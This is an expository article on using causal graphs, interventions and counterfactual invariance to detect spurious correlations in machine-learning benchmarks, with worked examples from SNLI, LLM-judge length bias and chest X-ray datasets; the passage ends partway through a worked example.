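# Using causal inference to find spurious correlations in machine-learning benchmarks

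## Spurious correlation as a causal question

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and researchers use it to compare machine-learning models. They treat the score as evidence of an ability. For example, if a model labels many pairs of sentences correctly, they conclude that it can work out how one sentence relates to another. This conclusion does not follow when another feature is correlated with the right answer and the model, or the scoring rule, responds to that feature instead. A spurious correlation is an association that a model or a score relies on but that does not reflect the relation the analyst wants to measure.

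Causal inference studies what would happen if someone changed something, rather than what tends to occur together. It is relevant to benchmarks because a high score is consistent with different causal explanations, such as that the model can reason or that its answers are long.

### Two running examples

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes a second sentence (the hypothesis) true, makes it false, or does neither. The three labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. To build SNLI, a large benchmark for this task, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption and had them write one hypothesis that was definitely true, one that was possibly true and one that was definitely false. Given a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one worker wrote the false sentence "A woman is not taking money for any of her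 sticks." Adding "not" is a quick way to write something false, and enough workers did it that negation words became a strong sign of contradiction. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises, the classifier could not have been doing inference, but it still labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label.

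Replacing the crowdworkers with language models does not remove the spurious correlations. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. Classifiers given only the resulting hypotheses reached 86 to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the human-written ones. Negation words also appeared in the machine-written contradictions.

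The second example concerns an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) tested one model and varied only a line of its prompt. The model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

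Newer judges differ considerably in length bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a very small length bias in all 21 judges it covers, but it uses only one benchmark and one rubric, and it warns against generalizing. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five judges still picked longer replies more often, while one tended to pick concise ones. Researchers should therefore measure length bias for each judge and task.

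The correlations in these two examples arise in different places. The one between negation and contradiction is in the dataset, where it links a feature of the input to its label before anyone trains a model. The one between reply length and winning arises in the evaluation, where it links a supposedly irrelevant property of the output to the model's score, so it would remain even if every question in AlpacaEval were faultless.

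An association in a dataset distorts a model's benchmark score only if the model has learned to use it. Gururangan and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing three leading models of the time on the examples their premise-blind classifier had got wrong. Accuracy fell from about 85–87% on the full SNLI test set to 69–73% on these examples. This suggests the models relied on the same clues as the classifier, although examples that a simple classifier gets wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

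### Causes, graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. The arrows never form a loop. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it means that A has no direct effect on B. For the judge, a first graph would have arrows from the choice of model to reply length, from length to the verdict, and directly from model to verdict. The last arrow represents everything about the reply other than its length.

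An intervention, written do(A = a), sets the variable A to the value a from outside the system. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) write each variable as a function of its direct causes plus some noise. Intervening on A replaces A's equation with the constant a and leaves every other equation unchanged, which removes all arrows into A from the graph. This assumes that the other equations would in fact stay the same if someone intervened on A.

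A word can predict a label without affecting it, so observing the word and setting it by intervention can give quite different probabilities for the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows this with a toy grammar that generates restaurant reviews, in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. Suppose 80% of pizza reviews and 20% of sushi reviews are positive, and both foods are equally common. Then P(positive | pizza) = 0.8. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in a finished review doesn't change its sentiment, so P(positive | do(pizza)) is the overall rate, 0.5.

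A word can also affect the sentiment of a review without correlating with the label. Suppose half the positive reviews say "is delicious" and half say "isn't disappointing", while half the negative reviews say "is disappointing" and half say "isn't delicious". The word "isn't" is equally common in both groups, so its correlation with the label is zero, but deleting it from any review that contains it flips the sentiment. A search based only on correlations would miss "isn't" and flag "pizza".

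Potential outcomes are another way to write the same ideas. Y(a) is the value the outcome would take in a given case if A were set to a. For a question put to the judge, Y(long) is the verdict if the reply is long and Y(short) is the verdict if it is short. The effect of length for that question is Y(long) − Y(short), and the average causal effect is the mean of this difference over all the questions, E[Y(long) − Y(short)]. In a benchmark, researchers can observe both potential outcomes by showing the judge both versions of the reply, whereas in medicine each patient either takes the drug or does not, so one outcome is always missing.

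The two versions are hard to make. Wang and colleagues give the effect of obesity on heart disease as a classic case of an ill-defined treatment. "A longer reply" is ill-defined too, because one can lengthen a reply with padding or with a missing step of the argument. The prompt that asked for as much detail as possible probably produced some of each. *Judging the Judges* tests the two separately. All five judges mostly chose the complete reply, as they should, when the shorter one was a truncated version of it. Two of the five marked the longer reply down when the extra length was filler.

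Three positions in a causal graph come up constantly.

A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlated even if neither affects the other. In SNLI, the instruction to write a false sentence is a confounder because it determines the hypothesis's label and also makes the worker more likely to write "not". Confounding can affect model scores too. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router, a program that assigns each user query to one of several models. The router sends harder queries to the larger model. In the logs, the larger model can then look worse than the small one, because difficulty affects both which model answers and how good the answer is.

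A mediator is a variable on the causal path from a cause to its effect. Reply length mediates the effect of model choice on the judge's verdict, since one model writes longer replies than another and length affects the verdict.

We generally can't distinguish a mediator from a confounder using data alone. The chain model → length → verdict and the fork model ← length → verdict both imply that model and verdict are unrelated once length is fixed. We choose the chain because we know that a reply's length does not determine which model wrote it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, makes this point against the old textbook definition of a confounder as anything associated with both treatment and outcome, which mediators also satisfy. Dubois and colleagues call length a confounder in some places and a mediator in others, although their method treats it as a mediator. The distinction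 matters because holding a confounder fixed removes a bias, whereas holding a mediator fixed removes part of the effect, which is right only if the analyst wants to exclude that part.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Suppose a leaderboard lists only models with a win rate above some threshold, and that good content and long replies both raise the win rate. A terse model can then make the list only if its content is very good. Length and quality will therefore be negatively associated among the listed models, even if they are unrelated across all models. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a confounder can cause bias when the analyst does not condition on it, while a collider can cause bias when the analyst does.

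Selection bias is an association created by which cases get into the data. It often arises because inclusion in the sample is a collider, a common effect of the associated variables. Gururangan and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they considered cleaning SNLI. Deleting the contradictions that contain the word "no", the obvious repair, would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. Because the filter depends on both the word and the label, it would reverse the correlation, making "no" evidence against contradiction instead of for it.

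These cases lead to a rule for what to hold fixed. A backdoor path is any path between cause and outcome that begins with an arrow into the cause, such as model ← difficulty → success in the router's logs. To measure the whole effect of A on Y, an analyst should hold fixed enough variables to block every backdoor path, but should not hold fixed anything that A affects.

### Identification and estimation

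Identification means determining whether a causal quantity can be computed from the available data under stated assumptions. Estimation means computing that quantity well from a finite sample, which gets easier with more data, while identification does not.

Frauen and colleagues use the length-biased judge to explain the difference. If the judge systematically favours long replies and there are no unbiased human labels to check it against, the effect of a design change on real users is not identified. In an invented example, users would split evenly between a new model and the baseline, but the judge's bias lifts the new model's win rate to 58%. With 805 simple win-or-lose verdicts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55 to 61%. With a hundred times as many, it narrows to 57.7 to 58.3%, still centred on the wrong value.

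When identification does succeed, it rests on assumptions that somebody can write down and dispute. The commonest route is adjustment, which means comparing like with like on measured variables. With A as the cause, Y as the outcome and L as the measured confounders, the formula is

ACE = Σ P(L = l) · { E[Y | A = 1, L = l] − E[Y | A = 0, L = l] },

where ACE is the average causal effect and the sum runs over the values l of L. In words: compare the two conditions within each kind of case, then average the differences using how common each kind is overall.

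In an invented set of logs from the same router, the small model answers 90 easy queries and 10 hard ones, and succeeds on 80% of the easy and 40% of the hard. The large model answers 10 easy queries and 90 hard ones, and succeeds on 90% and 50%. Overall, the small model succeeds on 76% of its queries and the large model on 54%. But the large model does ten percentage points better at each level of difficulty, so its advantage after adjusting for difficulty is also ten points.

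That calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that difficulty was the only factor that influenced both the choice of model and the outcome, so that among equally hard queries the choice was as good as random. The second is positivity, which requires that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each condition. If the router had never sent a hard query to the small model, the logs would contain no data on the small model's success rate for hard queries.

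The first assumption is the more uncomfortable of the two because observational data cannot confirm it. According to Pearl, the influence of a causal assumption stays substantial however large the sample gets, unlike that of a Bayesian prior, which tends to fade as the sample grows.

### What counts as spurious

In statistics, a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal but comes from chance or a third variable. Pearl lists spurious correlation among the concepts that cannot be defined from a probability distribution alone. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word in other ways. For *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) read 287 papers and sorted them by why their authors seemed to object to the correlations they studied. A paper could fall under several headings.

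| Complaint about the correlation | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalize to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is harmful | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

A feature that is bad by one of these standards is often bad by all of them. For example, one well-known model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and the token's position varied between hospitals. But each standard can also give a different result from the others.

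A non-causal correlation can be stable and useful. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The phase of the moon drives both, and neither affects the other, but moonlight would still predict tides fairly well and would continue to do so. Eisenstein argues that non-causal correlations are usually fragile, because the frequencies behind them change from one source of text to the next while the meanings of words stay the same. The tide example is an exception because its confounder, the phase of the moon, is so regular.

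A correlation can be causal and still unwanted. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, point out that workers' habits confound negation with the label in SNLI, but negation also changes what a sentence means. They use two probabilities to distinguish such features from irrelevant ones. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in an example with both the feature and the label, the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with neither would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model needs to use it but should not predict the label from it alone. When Joshi and colleagues removed features like "not" from a model's internal representation, performance dropped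 significantly. They formally define a feature as spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient, and acknowledge that this definition is strict enough to include nearly every feature in language.

The most common complaint about spurious correlations is that they are unstable. The association between negation and contradiction has this fault too, since it appears in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions, according to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021). *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) makes instability part of the definition, calling correlations spurious because they tend to change when real-world data shift. Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely say which shifts they mean, which matters because no correlation holds under every conceivable shift.

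A model that relies on a stable correlation can still cause harm. Online abuse is disproportionately aimed at minority groups, so words for those groups are correlated with toxic comments, and Bell and Wang count this as a true and stable association. A moderation system that uses that correlation will flag people who are merely describing themselves.

Reply length shows a problem with the standard of human-likeness, which accepts a feature if a person would use it. AlpacaEval's designers at first did not control for length because human raters in their data had a similar bias toward longer replies. By this standard, there was nothing to fix. Once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making models wordier, and length was no longer a reliable sign of quality. Human-likeness is also an odd standard for a system meant to outdo people. A diagnostic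 model, for example, may well succeed through patterns no radiologist looks for.

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious depends on the observer, and they are partly right. Someone predicting which reply users will vote for should take length into account, because it sways users, but someone judging which reply is more accurate should not. Nothing in the data determines which of these goals to pursue. Eisenstein likewise holds that spurious correlation can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

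However, the purpose determines only which question to ask. The second analyst requires a judge to give the same verdict on two replies with the same content, whatever their length. This is a claim about do(length), and it can be shown false by an experiment or, given a graph and its assumptions, by existing data. In Dubois and colleagues' experiment, the win rate moved by 41 points. The judge's departure from the requirement is the part of that change not justified by the extra detail.

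## Drawing the causal graph behind a benchmark

To draw a benchmark's causal graph, an analyst first has to find out how the data came about, because the dataset's statistics are not enough. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) compares two medical datasets in which a patient characteristic predicts the diagnosis. In one, older patients have more Alzheimer's disease because age is a real risk factor. In the other, race predicts skin biopsy results because unequal access to healthcare affects who reaches a dermatology clinic and so enters the data. Observational data alone cannot distinguish the two situations, but they call for different models. Ignoring age would lose useful information about Alzheimer's, while ignoring race might be right for the skin biopsies.

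Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, recommend starting with the documentation on how people collected and annotated the data. The analyst then decides whether the input causes the label, checks for differences between data sources and for selection bias, and draws the graph last. Their advice is for medical researchers, but the same order works for text.

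### Reconstructing how the data came about

The first step is to decide which way the arrow between input and label points. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the input beforehand. When a radiologist outlines a tumour on a scan, different pixels would have led to a different outline, so the image causes the label. A model that predicts the outline from the image is doing causal prediction, from cause to effect. If the label is a laboratory result from a tissue sample, editing the scan would not have changed it. The disease causes the appearance of the scan, and the laboratory result stands in for the disease. Predicting the result from the scan is therefore anticausal prediction, from effect to cause.

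The same photographs of moles can support both kinds of task, depending on where the labels come from. A dermatologist's diagnosis by eye is an effect of the mole's appearance, while a biopsy result is a proxy for a cause of that appearance.

Apart from its role in spurious correlations, the causal direction between images and labels affects whether extra unlabelled images are useful. In a causal task, the distribution of the images carries no information about how people turn images into labels, so unlabelled images should in theory be of little use, though they may help in an anticausal task. Castro and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this systematically in medical imaging.

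It isn't always obvious whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. If a program extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, the image seems to be a cause of the label, since the radiologist looked at it before writing, though the radiologist may have relied more on a blood test. Eisenstein points out a similar ambiguity in text, where the writer may have had the label in mind or an annotator may have chosen it after reading. When both happened, the graph needs two label variables, one for what the writer intended and one for what the annotator decided.

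The common causes come next. They are often facts about where an example came from, such as the website, the author or the hospital, and they are easy to overlook because they may not appear as columns in the dataset.

The analyst also needs to know how researchers selected the cases in the dataset. Castro and colleagues distinguish types of selection by what they depend on. If researchers discard blurry scans, selection depends only on the image, and the probability of a diagnosis given an image, P(Y | X), stays the same among the scans they keep. If they recruit a fixed number of sick and healthy patients, selection depends only on the label, which changes how common the disease is but not what it looks like. Selection that depends on both can create a new association between image and label, and Castro and colleagues give curated benchmark datasets as an example.

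Benchmarks for AI agents have filters too. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) draws causal graphs for several of them, including WebShop, in which an agent shops on a simulated website. The agent mostly sees products that the search engine ranks highly. If two unrelated attributes both raise a product's rank, they tend to be negatively associated among the products shown. Of the paper's 21,972 validated pairs of spurious correlations, 10,545 came from WebShop, and *The Trap of Trajectory* attributes many of these to colliders of this kind.

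The last step is to establish what the annotators saw. Any information they had that the model doesn't receive may need its own arrow into the label. For example, an annotator who knows a tumour's grade may draw its boundary differently.

### Product reviews with helpfulness votes

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) considers a model that uses the text of a product review to predict how many "helpful" votes the review will get. Site users read the review before voting, so the text causes the label. Suppose the analyst wants the predictions to reflect quality regardless of sentiment, but changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" changes the prediction.

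A complete graph would need a variable for every property of the text that matters, including topic, tone and quality of writing. Veitch and colleagues avoid this by dividing the text into three parts according to their causal roles:

- what sentiment does not affect, such as the topic, which may affect the votes
- what sentiment affects but which has no effect on the votes
- what sentiment affects and which does affect the votes.

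A review's sentiment and its "helpful" votes can be correlated for two reasons. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful, giving the path sentiment → detail → votes. Or people who buy books may write more cheerful reviews and also be more willing to click "helpful", giving sentiment ← product type → votes. A model that relied on the product-type path could do badly on a site that sold few books. The path through detail is causal, and Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide whether it is spurious for the purpose at hand.

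If the label is the star rating instead of the votes, the arrow reverses. The reviewer's opinion of the film led to the words, so the task is anticausal. Veitch and colleagues imagine a model whose predicted rating changes when "Adam Sandler" is replaced with "Hugh Grant", which suggests that the model relies on the film's genre. Genre and rating might be correlated because fans of romantic comedies rate more generously than fans of horror. Filtering the dataset could also create a correlation. If it includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, horror will look better in the data than it is overall.

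The two graphs lead to different requirements for a model. If product type confounds sentiment and votes, and there is no selection, a model that ignores sentiment should give the same distribution of predictions for positive and negative reviews. In the star-rating graph, a model that ignores genre should, among films with the same rating, give the same distribution of predictions for every genre. A model generally can't meet both requirements, and training it to meet the wrong one may leave the unwanted dependence in place or discard useful information.

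### Inference sentences written to order

The sentence pairs in SNLI are a clear case of anticausal data collection. The workers' instructions fixed the label before they wrote the hypothesis. The graph therefore has arrows into the hypothesis from the premise, from the label and from the worker's habits:

premise → hypothesis ← label, with worker's habits → hypothesis.

There is no arrow between premise and label, because workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. The premise alone should therefore not help predict the label. The hypothesis is a collider, so the premise becomes informative about the label once the hypothesis is known. The benchmark is supposed to test this relation. The hypothesis can also predict the label without the premise, through the arrow from label to hypothesis. The premise-blind classifier could succeed this way, by using "not" as a sign that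 the worker had to write a false sentence.

The graph also explains why edits to these sentences cause confusion. "The label" can mean either the instruction the worker received or the correct answer, which agree when the worker does the job properly. Inserting "not" into a finished hypothesis can't change the instruction, but it may well change whether the hypothesis is true given the premise, and so the correct answer. An analyst who edits the text therefore has to relabel it, and the new label is an effect of the text.

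### Medical images from different hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) trained a model to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The training images came from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% had a pneumonia label, and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On new images from the same two places, the model had an AUC of 0.931. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

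Ranking the images by hospital alone scored 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the model within each hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. On images from a third source, in Indiana, it scored 0.815.

In the graph, pneumonia → image is the relation that the model should use. The graph also includes hospital → image, because hospitals differ in their scanners, image processing and metal tokens. Hospital and pneumonia are correlated because hospitals treat different patients. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. A model can therefore recognise the hospital from the image and use it to predict pneumonia. A separate network, trained only to identify the hospital, did so correctly for more than 99.9% of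 the NIH and Mount Sinai test images, partly by using the metal token in the corner of the image.

Zech and colleagues then directly varied the association between hospital and disease. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
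|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more unequal the training hospitals were, the higher the model scored on them and the lower it scored in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that dataset had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is what the graph predicts.

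The graph may need one more arrow, hospital → label. A program labelled the Mount Sinai images from radiologists' reports, and it counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. This standard was looser than at the other two sources, so part of the gap between 34.2% and 1.2% may come from labelling rather than from sicker patients. Zech and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

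Jones and colleagues call these mechanisms prevalence, annotation and presentation disparities. In a prevalence disparity, the disease is more common in some groups than in others. In an annotation disparity, people label the disease differently in different groups. In a presentation disparity, the disease itself looks different, for example because one region refers patients for ultrasound at a later stage. Resampling the data can correct a prevalence disparity, but correcting an annotation disparity may mean relabelling the images. Jones and colleagues know of no general remedy for presentation disparities except better data.

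*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) still lists scanner artefacts, acquisition protocols and hospital workflows among the sources of shortcuts.

### Should any single word predict the label?

Drawing a causal graph takes knowledge and effort. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a rule for identifying spurious correlations in language data without one. They argue that understanding a sentence means combining its words, and that each word on its own is weak evidence of what the whole sentence means. For example, "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single feature, so with two labels, P(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. In a dataset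 for such a task, any correlation between one word and the label is spurious.

They model human bias as a filter. Someone draws examples from an ideal, balanced distribution. Whenever "amazing" appears in a negative example, the person rejects the example with probability r and draws again. Among the examples containing the word, all the positive ones survive and a share 1 − r of the negative ones do. The probability of a positive label given the word is therefore

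1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 this is 0.5, with r = 0.5 it is two thirds, and with r = 1 it is 1. The sample size does not appear in the formula, so collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not remove it. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the result is similar to that of real datasets, not that people really write datasets this way. In SNLI, workers used the word because of the label, and there were no rejected sentences.

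The model leads to a test. For a word that occurs n times, they compute

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label and p₀ is the share expected without bias, which is one third in SNLI. They set a strict threshold to allow for testing 28,000 words. By this formula, a word that occurs 100 times counts as biased if about 57% of its occurrences have the same label, while for one that occurs 10,000 times about 36% is enough. The test flags many more words than earlier methods had, including "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment.

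Models seem to have learned these weaker associations too. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a model trained on SNLI. The model's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the words with the highest z for that label than for the words with the lowest. They warn that single-word inputs are unnatural and may not show how a model treats the words in context.

Eisenstein replies to this proposal with a toy grammar of restaurant reviews. The first of its two steps for generating a sentence chooses a food and a sentiment together. Pizza with praise and sushi with complaints each have probability (1 + α)/4, while pizza with complaints and sushi with praise each have probability (1 − α)/4. Setting α = 0.6 gives the earlier example, in which 80% of pizza reviews are positive although changing the food never changes the sentiment. "Pizza" predicts the label unless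 α is zero.

The second step chooses the wording. The grammar expresses a positive sentiment plainly ("was delicious") with probability β₊, and otherwise negates a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). It expresses a negative sentiment plainly ("was disappointing") with probability β₋, and otherwise negates a positive adjective ("wasn't delicious"). Negation carries no information about the label if β₊ = β₋, and the adjective carries none if β₊ = 1 − β₋. Both conditions hold only when β₊ and β₋ are one half, which would require people to use a negation in half of what they say about food.

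If reviewers instead avoid negation 90% of the time, whether they are pleased or not, positive adjectives will appear in 90% of positive reviews and 10% of negative ones. This correlation is spurious by Gardner and colleagues' rule, yet it can arise from an ordinary preference for saying "delicious" over "not disappointing", without any bias in the annotators or the sampling. A larger grammar would need still more of these exact balances to satisfy the rule, and Eisenstein concludes that real text will almost never do so.

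In the opposite mismatch, where β₊ = β₋ = ½, "isn't" flips the sentiment but doesn't correlate with the label. The same is true of the adjective. A dataset can therefore pass Gardner and colleagues' test even though its label depends on the words that passed.

Eisenstein therefore recommends focusing on words that correlate with the label even though changing them would not change the label, such as "pizza" but not "delicious". Finding such words takes domain knowledge, because the data contain the correlations but not the effects of changing a word. It is enough to know, for instance, that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors were in the film; a full causal model of language is not needed.

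The two sides have partly different aims. Gardner and colleagues accept that a system built to classify real reviews should use "amazing". They object to a system relying on the word in a test of whether machines understand how language expresses sentiment, and for that purpose a balanced dataset makes sense even if people don't talk that way. But their rule is too broad as a general definition of spurious correlation. It treats "pizza" and "delicious" alike, although only the association with "pizza" would reverse among reviewers who prefer sushi. The z test is more useful for producing a list of suspect words for someone who knows the task to sort.

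Neither approach explains what many researchers find wrong with "not" in SNLI. In Eisenstein's grammar, negation and adjectives have the same status, since changing either can change the label. He says singling out negation would require a further principle.

### Reusable patterns for language-model evaluation

In *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025) offer three templates intended to make causal graphs easier to draw. Confounding covers a known common cause that researchers could control for, such as overlap between the benchmark and the training data. Mediation covers an effect that passes partly through a third variable, such as the wording of a prompt, which lies between the underlying problem and the model's response. Spurious correlation, which they draw as a dashed line, covers two variables that do not affect each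 other but are correlated for a reason that is usually unknown.

One of their case studies concerns arithmetic. Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that language models answer questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" more accurately when the numbers are common in their training data. Leeb and colleagues show that at least three graphs could describe research on this effect. In the simplest, a number's frequency is a confounder that affects both which numbers appear in the questions and how accurately the model answers.

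An imaginary team that picks numbers at random and never looks at the training data would draw the second graph. This team would still find that models answer wrongly more often for some numbers. It might invent a property called "difficulty" to explain this, although the rules of arithmetic are the same for every number. The third and most cautious graph connects frequency and accuracy with a dashed line, because Razeghi and colleagues had shown a correlation but not a causal effect. Researchers could help decide between the first and third graphs by training models on texts in which they had deliberately changed how often certain numbers occur.

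Another case study revisits Gardner and colleagues' work on repairing a biased dataset by making small edits to its examples. Under strong independence assumptions, they proved that the practical way to remove the bias is for half of the edits to flip the label. Leeb and colleagues say that a causal argument gives the same result more simply, by requiring that changing the word have an average effect of zero on the label.

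A zero average effect describes a word that should not matter, which is different from the half-flip rule, which describes how to edit a dataset so that no word predicts the label. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" has an average effect of zero and never flips the label. An edit that turned every negative review positive and left the positive ones alone would flip half the labels in a balanced dataset, but its average effect would be well above zero.

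Leeb and colleagues also argue that a graph doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. This is reasonable when an analyst uses the graph to decide what experiment to run, as in the arithmetic case, because the analyst can then use the results to correct the graph. An imperfect graph is riskier when the analyst uses it to choose a correction for existing data. In Veitch and colleagues' example of two kinds of review, a single reversed arrow leads to the wrong correction.

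### How graphs go wrong

The most common mistake is probably leaving out a common cause. Zech and colleagues found one within a single hospital, Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was more frequent on the inpatient wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%) and the two used scanners from different manufacturers. One of the scanners stored its images with the colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand, after a network had told the two departments apart without error. This suggests checking other datasets by training a model to predict the source of each example. If it succeeds, and label frequencies differ between sources, the source belongs in the graph.

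A drop in performance on data from elsewhere is another sign. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a type of dataset popular early in the pandemic. The images of COVID-19 patients came from publications and websites, and the other images came from a single American hospital. Any difference between the sources therefore also separated the labels, and adjusting for source was impossible because neither source had both kinds of case. Models trained on these images lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain.

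A good result on outside data is weaker evidence, because that data may have the same confounder. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a model could use positioning as a shortcut and still do well on the outside test.

An arrow can also point the wrong way or be missing. *CIV-DG* (2026), a method for training medical models on data from several hospitals, assumes that the choice of hospital affects the image but not the diagnostic label. Mount Sinai's looser labelling standard would violate this assumption. Some of these errors can be detected by checking whether variables that the graph implies are independent are in fact independent in the data.

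Other errors in the graph cannot be detected from the data. Jones and Glocker (2025) note in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that opposing causal models can be constructed to fit any dataset equally well. Software for discovering graphs has the same limitation. *The Trap of Trajectory* uses the PC algorithm, which tests for conditional independence to decide which variables to connect, but supplements it with prior knowledge of how each benchmark was designed.

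Finally, a graph may contain a variable that nobody can change without also changing another. CIFAR-S is an image benchmark whose makers turned some of the pictures grey to make colour a spurious clue. One study found that training a model to ignore this clue made it worse at recognising the objects. Jones and colleagues later suggested that removing the colour had also changed how the objects themselves looked.

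"Style" is even harder to define as a variable. Someone who makes a review more formal will change its vocabulary and sentence length, and perhaps tone down its opinion, so do(style = formal) does not describe any one operation. As a result, the estimated effect depends on who did the rewriting. It helps to replace "style" with narrower variables that an experimenter can change separately, such as the number of words or the use of bullet points.

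## Testing the graph's predictions on data already collected

Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph often implies that two variables are independent, at least among cases that share the value of a third. An analyst who has a dataset and a model's predictions can test for this independence without writing new examples or collecting new labels. The analyst needs the graph first to know which independence to test, because the same predictions can satisfy one and violate another.

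### What an invariant predictor must satisfy

Let X be the input, Y the label and Z an attribute that should not matter, such as the genre of a film under review. X(z) is the text that would exist if Z had been z. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for any two values z and z′.

Invariance means that the prediction would have been the same if the irrelevant attribute had been different. This can't be checked directly in an ordinary dataset, which may contain someone's review of a horror film but not the review the same person would have written if the film had been a romantic comedy. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a consequence of invariance that can be tested on ordinary data.

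They start by splitting the text into three parts, as they did for product reviews. W is the part that Z does not affect. A predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends on W alone. So if the graph implies that W is independent of Z, an invariant predictor's output must also be independent of Z. Their theorem gives the conditions under which this holds.

| How the data arose | What an invariant predictor must satisfy |
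|---|---|
| The label affects the text (anticausal) | Independent of Z among cases with the same label |
| The text affects the label; confounding but no selection | Independent of Z over all cases |
| The text affects the label; selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | Independent of Z among cases with the same label |

In the anticausal case, Z and W are connected only through the label, for example by Z ← U → Y → W, where U is an unmeasured common cause. Comparing reviews with the same star rating blocks that path. If the text affects the label instead, as with helpfulness votes, the path is Z ← U → Y ← W. The label is then a collider, so the path is already blocked, and comparing reviews with the same votes would open it, making even an invariant predictor seem to depend on Z.

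Now suppose a site keeps or drops reviews according to both their sentiment (Z) and their helpfulness votes (Y). Using only the kept reviews opens the path W → Y → selection ← Z, and comparing reviews with the same label closes it. This works only if the association is purely spurious, meaning that once we know W and Z, the rest of the text adds no information about the label. If cheerful reviewers also write in more detail and that detail brings more votes, the label is a collider between detail and W, so comparing reviews with the same label creates a new association. When the text affects the label and the data are both confounded and selected, the theorem provides no test.

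### One set of predictions, two verdicts

Suppose a classifier says "yes" for 90% of true positives and 10% of true negatives, whatever the value of Z. In the data, 70% of cases with Z = 1 are positive and 30% of cases with Z = 0 are. Within each label the predictions have nothing to do with Z, so the classifier passes the conditional test. Its overall rates of saying "yes" are

- Z = 1: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%
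- Z = 0: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%.

It therefore fails the marginal test, which ignores the label, by 32 percentage points.

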